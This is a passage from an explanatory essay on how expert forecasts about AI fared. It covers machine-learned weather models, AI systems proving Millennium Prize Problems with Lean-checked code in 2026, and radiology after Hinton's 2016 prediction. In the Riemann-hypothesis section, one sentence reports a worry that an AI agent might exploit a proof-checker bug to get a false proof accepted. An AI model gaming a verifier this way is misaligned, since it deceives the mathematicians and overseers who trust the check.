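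GraphCast also beat its main rival, Pangu-Weather, on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Pangu-Weather's developers had reported. Huawei, a Chinese company, built Pangu-Weather and described it in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*. By 2024, at least eight research groups had claimed to beat ECMWF's physical model on some measures.

A developer's test of its own model deserves some suspicion, but in 2023 Chantry and colleagues at ECMWF independently tested two other models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, the second of which came from the chip company NVIDIA. They found that Pangu-Weather rivaled ECMWF's physical model on standard scores, even when both started from the same data and were judged against direct observations. It also tracked tropical cyclones about as well as the physical model over the first five days.

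Two days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted the centre of Cyclone Freddy in 2023 nearly correctly, but its winds were considerably less extreme than the real ones. Chantry and colleagues saw the same problem in other cases. They blamed the way developers had trained the models and did not consider it a fundamental limit of machine learning.

### Why learned forecasts blur

A simple example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a storm has a probability p of passing over a town. The wind will be 40 metres per second if it does and 10 if it does not. A forecast w has an expected squared error of

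p × (w − 40)² + (1 − p) × (w − 10)²

which is smallest when w = 40p + 10(1 − p). With even odds, the best forecast is 25 metres per second, a wind that will not occur in either case. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to give such averages. As the uncertainty grows, storms become wider and weaker on its maps.

Blurring a forecast can also improve its score, so it could have explained why GraphCast did better. To check, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by the amount that would most reduce their errors. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of the targets. But Lam and colleagues agreed that one blurred forecast cannot describe uncertainty, and called probabilistic forecasts "a crucial next step".

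Learned models can produce ensembles of forecasts with little computation. Chantry and colleagues imagined ensembles of 500 forecasts instead of 50. Developers also had to change the training so that each forecast would describe one plausible future instead of an average of many. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024) describes NeuralGCM, which combines a physical solver with learned components. Its ensemble forecasts were competitive with ECMWF's up to 15 days ahead. The objection about uncertainty was therefore fair for the first learned models, but it soon stopped applying to machine learning in general.

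### Heat, cold and wind

Average scores can hide poor forecasts of dangerous weather. In *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, Olivetti and Messori (2024) compared the errors of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on the hottest, coldest and windiest 5% of data points, and then on the most extreme 1%. The comparison covered most of 2020. All three models started from the same data, and each produced 702 forecasts at each lead time.

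GraphCast forecast all three kinds of 5% extreme significantly better than HRES worldwide at most lead times, especially in the tropics. HRES, the physical model, was better for cold extremes in Antarctica, Australia and New Zealand, and mostly better for hot extremes in Europe, North America and East Asia. The learned models did relatively worse on the most extreme 1% of cold, though Pangu-Weather beat the other models by up to 40% in East Asia a few days ahead.

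The learned models also tended to predict extremes that were too mild. In North America they underestimated the highest temperatures by about 2 degrees on average. Their disadvantage grew towards the tenth day, as one would expect from blurring. Olivetti and Messori suggested other causes too, including missing information about soil moisture and the sea surface.

The evidence for individual places was weak. Each grid point had only 36 extreme readings, and few of the differences in wind forecasts were statistically significant. Overall, learned forecasts were competitive on extremes, though less reliably than on ordinary weather. Schultz and colleagues' concern about rare events might have suggested a much stronger limit.

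Events more extreme than anything in the training data are a harder case. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes a first global assessment of record-breaking weather, also from 2026, which concluded that learned models are structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented conditions. This is plausible because a physical model's equations still apply beyond the old record, while a learned model learns only from past weather.

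Wessel, Spuler and colleagues disputed it in October 2026 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on extreme heat over land. The learned ensembles were clearly better in every region and at every lead time they considered, including for record-breaking heat, and missed fewer records. Weather station readings confirmed the result.

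They attribute many earlier failures to a mismatch between the kinds of forecast being compared. HRES describes one possible future, whereas a model trained on squared error gives something closer to an average of possible futures. If 15 of 50 possible futures break a record, the average may stay below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 30%, which an ensemble would show. Schultz and colleagues had warned in 2021 of a related problem, that testing only cases where an extreme occurred can discredit a skilful forecast. Olivetti and Messori's measure selects cases in this way.

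The October result weakens the claim that a learned model cannot predict extremes beyond those in its training data, at least for heat, but it does not cover rain or wind. A new record is also often only slightly above the old one, so predicting it does not show that such models would work in a very different climate.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. A hurricane researcher quoted in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) said that by the end of that Atlantic season the model was among the best at predicting the path and strength of storms. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) described the season as one in which such models matured.

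Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026) announced that the model could give an extra day of warning. A three-day forecast would then be about as useful as a two-day forecast had been before.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) uses figures for the 2026 season from outside DeepMind, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre. Up to early September, DeepMind's model had predicted storm paths better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the centre's official path forecasts, which is more impressive because the centre's forecasters could consult the model.

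Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm in early October. Conventional models had at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm proves little, but this result fits the record of two seasons. Not every learned model has been as successful, as Lowry (2026) emphasised in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

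The DeepMind model forecast storm strength well in 2025, which also suggests that the weak winds forecast in 2023 were a defect of particular models, as Chantry and colleagues had thought.

### Which reasons failed, and how fast opinion changed

The short record mattered much less than expected. GraphCast's 39 years of data, at six-hour intervals, contain about 57,000 snapshots, fewer than Dueben and Bauer used. But each snapshot contains more than 100,000 times as many numbers as theirs. The network also applies the same learned rules everywhere on Earth, so it can learn about a kind of storm that is rare in one town from the many examples elsewhere. Dueben and Bauer had noticed this advantage when they chose one network for all locations.

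Climate change harmed learned forecasts less than meteorologists feared, at least over a few years. A version of GraphCast trained on data up to 2017 was still competitive with HRES in 2021, and training on more recent data improved it further.

Learned models also made good ten-day forecasts without having conservation laws built in, though these laws may matter more in long simulations. The NeuralGCM paper noted that purely learned models had not shown enough stability for climate work, while its own hybrid model could track the climate for decades if researchers supplied the sea temperatures. Even the hybrid did not extrapolate to substantially different climates. Dueben and Bauer's doubts about long simulations have therefore held up better than their doubts about week-ahead forecasts.

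Chaos amplifies errors in the starting state whichever method calculates the next step, so it was never a good reason to prefer equations to learned models. Dueben and Bauer had listed it among the difficulties that both approaches share.

GraphCast and its rivals still depend on physical models. ECMWF's physical system helped to produce the ERA5 data they trained on, and they need data assimilation to supply each day's starting state. They can outperform the physical forecast because observations keep correcting ERA5, so it does not contain the errors that a forecast builds up over ten days. But they replace only the middle stage of the forecasting process. Schultz and colleagues had asked about replacing all of it, and GraphCast's results do not settle that question. Lam and colleagues wrote that their method should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

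Opinion at ECMWF changed quickly. Chantry and colleagues date the change to the 14 months between February 2022 and April 2023, which began a year after Schultz and colleagues' paper. Their June 2023 article, published less than two and a half years after the roadmap, said they had "extra routes to add" to it. The roadmap had called for at least five machine-learning applications in daily operations by the end of 2023. The June article reported the centre's first operational use of modern machine learning, a network that monitors observations. Progress on whole forecasts, which the roadmap had barely mentioned, came mostly from technology companies.

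In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned forecast model, the AIFS, operationally alongside its physical model. Two months earlier, its council had approved a strategy for 2025 to 2034 that gives machine learning a growing role in prediction.

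## What did mathematicians say AI could not do, and what happened by the end of 2026?

In June 2025 Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the institute's Millennium Prize Problems. Six of the seven were still open. By 20 November 2026 AI systems had solved two of those six.

### Doubts and hopes before the results

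In 1929 the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that no mechanical set of rules could solve all mathematical problems, and he thought this fortunate because otherwise mathematicians would have nothing left to do. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing confirmed his doubt by proving that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof.

Like the hardness proofs for protein folding, this theorem is about all possible cases, so it does not stop a computer from proving a particular statement that has a proof. In principle, a program could find the proof by checking every possible text in order of length. This search is as hopeless as Levinthal's, because 50 symbols can form about 10^170 texts of just 100 characters. A useful program needs to guess which steps are promising, and Hardy's argument has no bearing on how well a machine can guess.

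The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers was much more hopeful about machines. In a 2000 essay, he forecast that computers would become better than people at proving theorems before the end of the century. He also imagined an intermediate stage in which a mathematician would work through a problem in conversation with a computer. This was a bold claim about what was possible, though he cautiously allowed 99 years for it to come true.

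In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test made of hard, unpublished problems. The best models could solve fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had seen some of the hardest problems and thought AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved roughly a quarter of the test. That did not refute Tao, because a model could get that score without solving the hardest problems. But within two years AI was solving famous open problems, which are much harder than questions whose answers somebody already knows.

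Bridson's remark came seven months after Tao's. It may have been a fair description of the machines of the day, but anyone who used it to predict the next few years would have been badly misled, because the first solution came about 15 months later.

### The panel's estimate

In the late summer of 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made numerical forecasts on the same question. LEAP has asked its members for forecasts about AI every month since June 2025 and plans to continue for three years. It includes more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists, who also give their reasons. Another 60 members are superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Mathematicians are not one of the panel's groups, so its answers show what informed outsiders expected.

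In August and September 2025, LEAP's organisers asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained how he reached his own estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

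| By the end of | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

The median superforecaster agreed with the experts about 2030, giving a probability of 20.5%. But individual experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave at most 30%.

The history of the problems suggested much lower odds. Mayland reckoned that they had been around for about 100 years on average and that mathematicians had solved one. That is one solution in about 700 problem-years. If the rate stayed the same, the six open problems would produce a solution by the end of 2030 with a probability of about

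6 × 5.3 / 700 ≈ 4.5%

and that includes solutions by people alone. The panel's 20% therefore already assumed that AI would speed things up a good deal.

Mayland gave a higher estimate mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis's timing was nearly right, although a different company solved one first. Press reports had suggested that DeepMind was working on the Navier–Stokes equations, the first of the problems that AI solved.

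The panel's record is hard to score because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

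Mayland gave 2027 only 2% because, with the two-year wait, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. None did, so the answer for 2027 will be no, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The experts' 10% was therefore too high for the question as worded. They may have overlooked the rule, or answered the more natural question of whether AI would find a solution by then, for which 10% was much too low. The 2030 question is still open. A proof would have to be published by the end of 2028, and the institute took seven years to award the only prize it had given.

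### How a language model works with Lean

A language model can write plausible mathematical arguments that contain mistakes. Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, catches the mistakes. The model breaks a theorem into small steps, called lemmas, and writes each one as Lean code. Lean accepts the code or reports where it fails, in which case the model tries again.

A proof checker such as Lean makes an unreliable model useful. If a model has a 1 in 20 chance of proving a lemma correctly on each attempt, 100 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and Lean can identify it. Without a checker, errors accumulate. If a proof has 800,000 lemmas and each has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about e^(−80), which is practically zero. Martin Hairer's complaint in June 2026 that AI "doesn't always do it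 right" is therefore much less serious for mathematics that people can formalize in Lean.

People still have to check what the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is 3 or more. A programmer who writes "natural numbers" in Lean instead has made the statement false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the wrong statement as a perfectly good sentence, though it will never accept a proof of it. The danger is greater when a wrong statement happens to be true and easy to prove.

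Some problems take a lot of code just to state. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's library of standard mathematics. Someone would have to read those lines before trusting a proof of the conjecture.

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic showed that its model had translated the 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13.4 million lines of Lean code in 11 days. Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to work on the same theorem. He pointed out in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had promised his funders other things too, such as a guide to help people explore the modern proof. But for the Fermat proof itself, he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, which was less than Anthropic delivered.

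The translation added nothing to what mathematicians knew about Fermat's theorem. Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure that it was proved. To him, the news was that AI could now translate thousands of pages of difficult mathematics from start to finish.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

Four days later OpenAI announced a new result about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes with time:

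∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here p is the pressure, ν measures how sticky the fluid is, and f is any outside force. The fluid is assumed to have constant density. The Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI proved that a blow-up can happen.

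The model was not available to the public. According to OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and then set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof four days later. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it, if it held up to further scrutiny, the most important proof yet by an AI model by a significant margin.

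Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the main approach, a method called forcing in which a carefully chosen outside force drives the fluid towards a blow-up. The institute's official description of the problem allows such a force. Córdoba told Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, that the two of them were "a little bit in shock". His surprise is informative because he knew better than almost anyone how much work the method still needed, though he expressed it only after the announcement.

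There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, with heavy use of AI. In August they showed that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started its own effort after hearing of their progress and used the same method. Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work had influenced the company's proof.

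The dispute matters for a claim that AI cannot have its own ideas, because a hint about which method to try can save a great deal of searching. It matters much less for Bridson's remark, because even if OpenAI had known the method, its agents still had to turn it into a complete proof, and a complete proof is something serious to say about the problem.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The company later withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of those had code. Buzzard warned readers not to assume that the code always covered a paper's main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. For example, one paper claimed to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. People had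 not run all the tests, but Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining ones would fail.

The most important result concerned the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s with a real part above 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other complex numbers. The places where it equals zero control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

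The hypothesis gives a remarkably precise count of the primes. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, and adding up these densities gives an estimate Li(x) of the number of primes up to x. If π(x) is the true number, the hypothesis implies that, for x of at least 2,657,

|π(x) − Li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by at most 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

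OpenAI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It requires only that the nontrivial zeros lie to the left of some fixed line with a real part below 1, so the possible error in the prime count is larger than under the full hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University nevertheless said that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences followed from it.

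Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none. The mathematician Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Radziwiłł had developed. The article gave no dated statement of the expectation, so it is weak evidence of what mathematicians had believed. If they did believe it, they were wrong about what the problem required as well as about what AI could do. If fewer problems need new concepts than mathematicians expected, a machine that recombines known ideas can solve more of them.

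AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced on 26 October that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption in theoretical computer science. Roughly, the hypothesis was that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles always grows exponentially with their size.

### The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November

In August, Scientific American ran an article by Howlett, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. The headline was correct, because Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. Just over three months later, Alpöge released the proof he had made with Claude.

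Volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody could read all of it in a day, but the checkers only needed to answer the four questions that Buzzard had set out the week before.

They first had to know that the formal statement was the right one. This was easier than for the Hodge conjecture, because the Riemann hypothesis takes only a couple of lines in Lean and specialists had already added it to Mathlib. In ordinary notation, the formal statement is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but Lean still has to assign it a value.

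Then the code had to compile, meaning that Lean had to process it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption. Sutherland listed his tests in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

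The checkers then had to confirm that the code proved Mathlib's statement, not a subtly altered copy. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file containing only the official statement, and two independent programs compared it with Alpöge's theorem.

Finally, they had to rule out a mistake in Lean itself, which relies on a small core program, the kernel, to check each step. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, recalled in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI had become very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that people had found several in the kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, although Breitner had never seen one try without being asked.

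He had just written a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. On Sutherland's computer, it accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. An unrelated checker, nanoda, also accepted it, in 28 minutes.

These tests leave very little doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They also cover the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Mathematicians sometimes use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for statements about much broader families of functions, which these tests do not cover.

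### What Alpöge contributed

The main evidence about how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is a four-page note by Alpöge, which Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length. Alpöge wrote that he had set the direction. He had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he found the more general situation in which they might work. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

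The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which curves over finite number systems replace the whole numbers. The idea behind his method is easy to state. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated zeros as often as they repeat. If one can build a polynomial that vanishes m times at each of N points, then N × m cannot exceed D, so

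N ≤ D / m

A high multiplicity m therefore gives a tight limit on the number of points, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity.

Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion, which was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand links. Alpöge expected this one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

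So a human expert chose the approach, and the machine supplied a central idea and nearly all of the detailed argument. If the account is right, it counts against the view that AI can only carry out a person's plan. But the account comes from an employee of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut. In his note, Alpöge rejected the cynical reading of the timing. He also admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the proof, which makes it more believable that he didn't write them.

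By his timeline, the final stretch took six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and started from AI-generated mathematics that another company, OpenAI, had announced. The collaboration closely resembles the conversations between mathematician and computer that Gowers imagined in 2000, except that Gowers expected them to help with much less.

### Why Metaculus still pointed to 2035

In July, Metaculus users typically expected someone to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with or without AI, in the 2040s. Just before the announcement, their typical forecast had moved up only to around 2035. Claude did no better, giving a proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window.

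The Metaculus figure shows that forecasters were surprised, but it exaggerates how slow they thought progress would be. Mowshowitz pointed out that many users don't keep their entries up to date. Suppose 60 of 100 people entered dates after 2040 last spring and never came back, while the other 40 now expect a proof in 2028. The median is still after 2040, even though every active user expects a proof within two years. A site can reduce this problem by giving recent entries more weight, but can't eliminate it that way.

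The shift from the 2040s to 2035 partly reflects people who changed their minds and partly newcomers who had never held the older view. Mowshowitz guessed that an up-to-date forecast would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. That seems right, because OpenAI's October release gave a well-informed forecaster strong reasons to expect an earlier date, but a proof within six weeks would still have looked very unlikely. A proper measure of the expectation would include only forecasts that people made or confirmed after 6 October.

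After the proof, some forecasters quickly became much more optimistic. On one real-money betting market, the implied chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% within about a week. P versus NP, another of the Millennium problems, asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz considered the rise an overreaction.

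### Who changed their minds

Buzzard is one of the few mathematicians who compared their new view with their old one. On 21 November he introduced a guest post, Taylor (2026), *Lean for the working mathematician*, which explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check a paper in Lean. He wrote that he suspected he would not have believed the post if someone had shown it to him in 2024. This is a hedged recollection, but it doesn't flatter him, and his five-year plan for Fermat's theorem supports it. He would hardly have planned the project that way if he had expected AI to finish the central task in 11 days.

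Other reactions show surprise without revealing what the person had thought before. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the quasi-Riemann result the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far "by quite a margin", a judgement that was out of date within five weeks. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester found the 250,000-page length of the written draft more surprising than the claim that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Kit Yates suggested in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that people would remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

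Specialists in computer-checked proof had stopped arguing about whether AI could prove theorems. After the October release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good" at proving them. They worried that translating all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible, as some were urging, could do lasting damage if done badly.

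### A proof that nobody can explain

Some critics deny that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in the full sense. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to understand and share a proof. A reader can in principle check every step of an ordinary proof, but with 17 million lines of code, the reader has to trust the checking programs and the people who ran them. When Alpöge released the argument, nobody, including him, could explain it from beginning to end.

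A narrower definition of proof also has a long tradition. The mathematician Thomas Hales, who used a computer to prove the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. Alpöge's proof is better by this standard than most published ones, which, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, contain gaps and small mistakes.

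One side wants a proof to establish that a result is true, while the other also wants to understand why. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets the first need. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers that assume the hypothesis, and the conclusions are now theorems that people can use without understanding Alpöge's code. But mathematicians also hoped that the proof would give them methods for other problems, and a method that no person understands is hard to reuse.

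The objection does not show that the earlier doubts were right, because Bridson's remark was about whether AI could contribute to the Millennium problems, and LEAP's question was about solving them.

AI proofs can be readable. Number theorists had begun to work through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, and they recognised their own techniques in it. Alpöge is more optimistic about this than Scott Aaronson, and expects his own argument to become much simpler, "likely immediately".

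## Where were the doubts right, or the hopes too high?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

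The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalled that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's forecast that software would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition, but the advice also depended on hospitals, regulators, insurers and radiologists' other work. Gans wrote this almost ten years later, but *Prediction Machines*, a book he co-wrote in 2018, had already listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine.

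### Reading scans

The forecast came true early on narrow tasks. CheXNet, a neural network released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models.

Most of these models do one task on one kind of scan. About 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans in American hospitals. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one. These models often don't meet Carbone's condition that the training data resemble the data the model will be used on.

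An older technology had already shown that good test results do not guarantee better care. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on breast X-rays, after trials in which doctors did better with it than without. By 2010 US doctors used it for about 74% of these X-rays. But Mousa describes a study of 43 clinics in which the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without marks was clean.

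General-purpose models are closer to what Hinton had in mind, because they can process any scan. In September 2025, researchers at Ashoka University in India released a test called Radiology's Last Exam. Radiologists got 83% of the cases right and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that a Google model had outscored the trainees but not the qualified radiologists.

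The second version, in 2026, also asked for a level of confidence in each answer. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains the scoring. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. If s points are at stake and the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

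s × p − s × (1 − p) = s × (2p − 1)

so it pays to answer only when p is above one half. Over 200 cases, with 2,000 points available, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone the leading model was nearly level with the radiologists.

On this evidence, Hinton's forecast about the task was right for many single findings well before 2021, and nearly right for general reading by 2026. The models in the test could not identify which cases to refer to a person. Newer models have appeared since and may do this better.

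### Why radiologists kept their jobs

The advice was wrong. The number of radiologists enrolled with Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, rose 17.3% from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to ITN (2024). *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, which counts slightly differently, gives 37,482 for 2023 and projects 47,119 for 2055 even if the number of training places stays fixed. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that there were 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026 and that average pay had reached $571,000.

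Some of the evidence journalists cite against Hinton's forecast about radiologists concerns a different profession. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, while radiologists are the doctors who interpret the images.

Radiologists have kept their jobs while adopting AI. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, answered by the head of every radiology department in the UK, found that three-quarters of departments used AI, up from 69% in 2024, and 58% used it to help find features on scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. In a network of 20 imaging centres that Antonopoulos describes, 91% of radiologists had used AI tools by mid-2025. Yet the most successful use in the census, drafting reports,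 reduced the workload in only 24% of the departments that tried it. The college says that the UK is short of 2,300 radiologists and that AI does not reduce the number of doctors it needs, as Digital Health's *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR* reports. The college represents the profession, so its view of how many radiologists the country needs is not neutral.

A simple calculation shows how a machine could take over the task without emptying the job. A 2012 study in three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that and nobody had to check it, the same staff could handle

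1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

times as many scans. Growth in demand of 56% would absorb the whole gain. That is a large increase, but it has happened before. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, which doctors could read much faster, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The 36% comes from hospital staff, however. For a radiologist who reads scans from home all day, the share is much higher and the protection weaker.

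Law and insurance also limit how much of radiologists' work machines do. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes by itself. So the profession's survival does not prove that machines are incapable of doing more of its work.

In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* adds that he admitted to overestimating the speed of change. His 2016 wording supports him on the forecast that deep learning would "do better" than radiologists, but his advice to stop training radiologists was plainly about the profession. That advice may have made the shortage of radiologists slightly worse. A physician writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other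 careers because of such predictions.

### 160 teams and six outcomes

In radiology the software could do much of the task. In the social sciences, the predictions themselves have disappointed.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the result of the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship, whether it was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took job training. Competitors saw the outcomes for half of the families and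 predicted the rest, so the test was blind, like CASP.

The 160 teams used many kinds of machine learning. The organisers scored each set of predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

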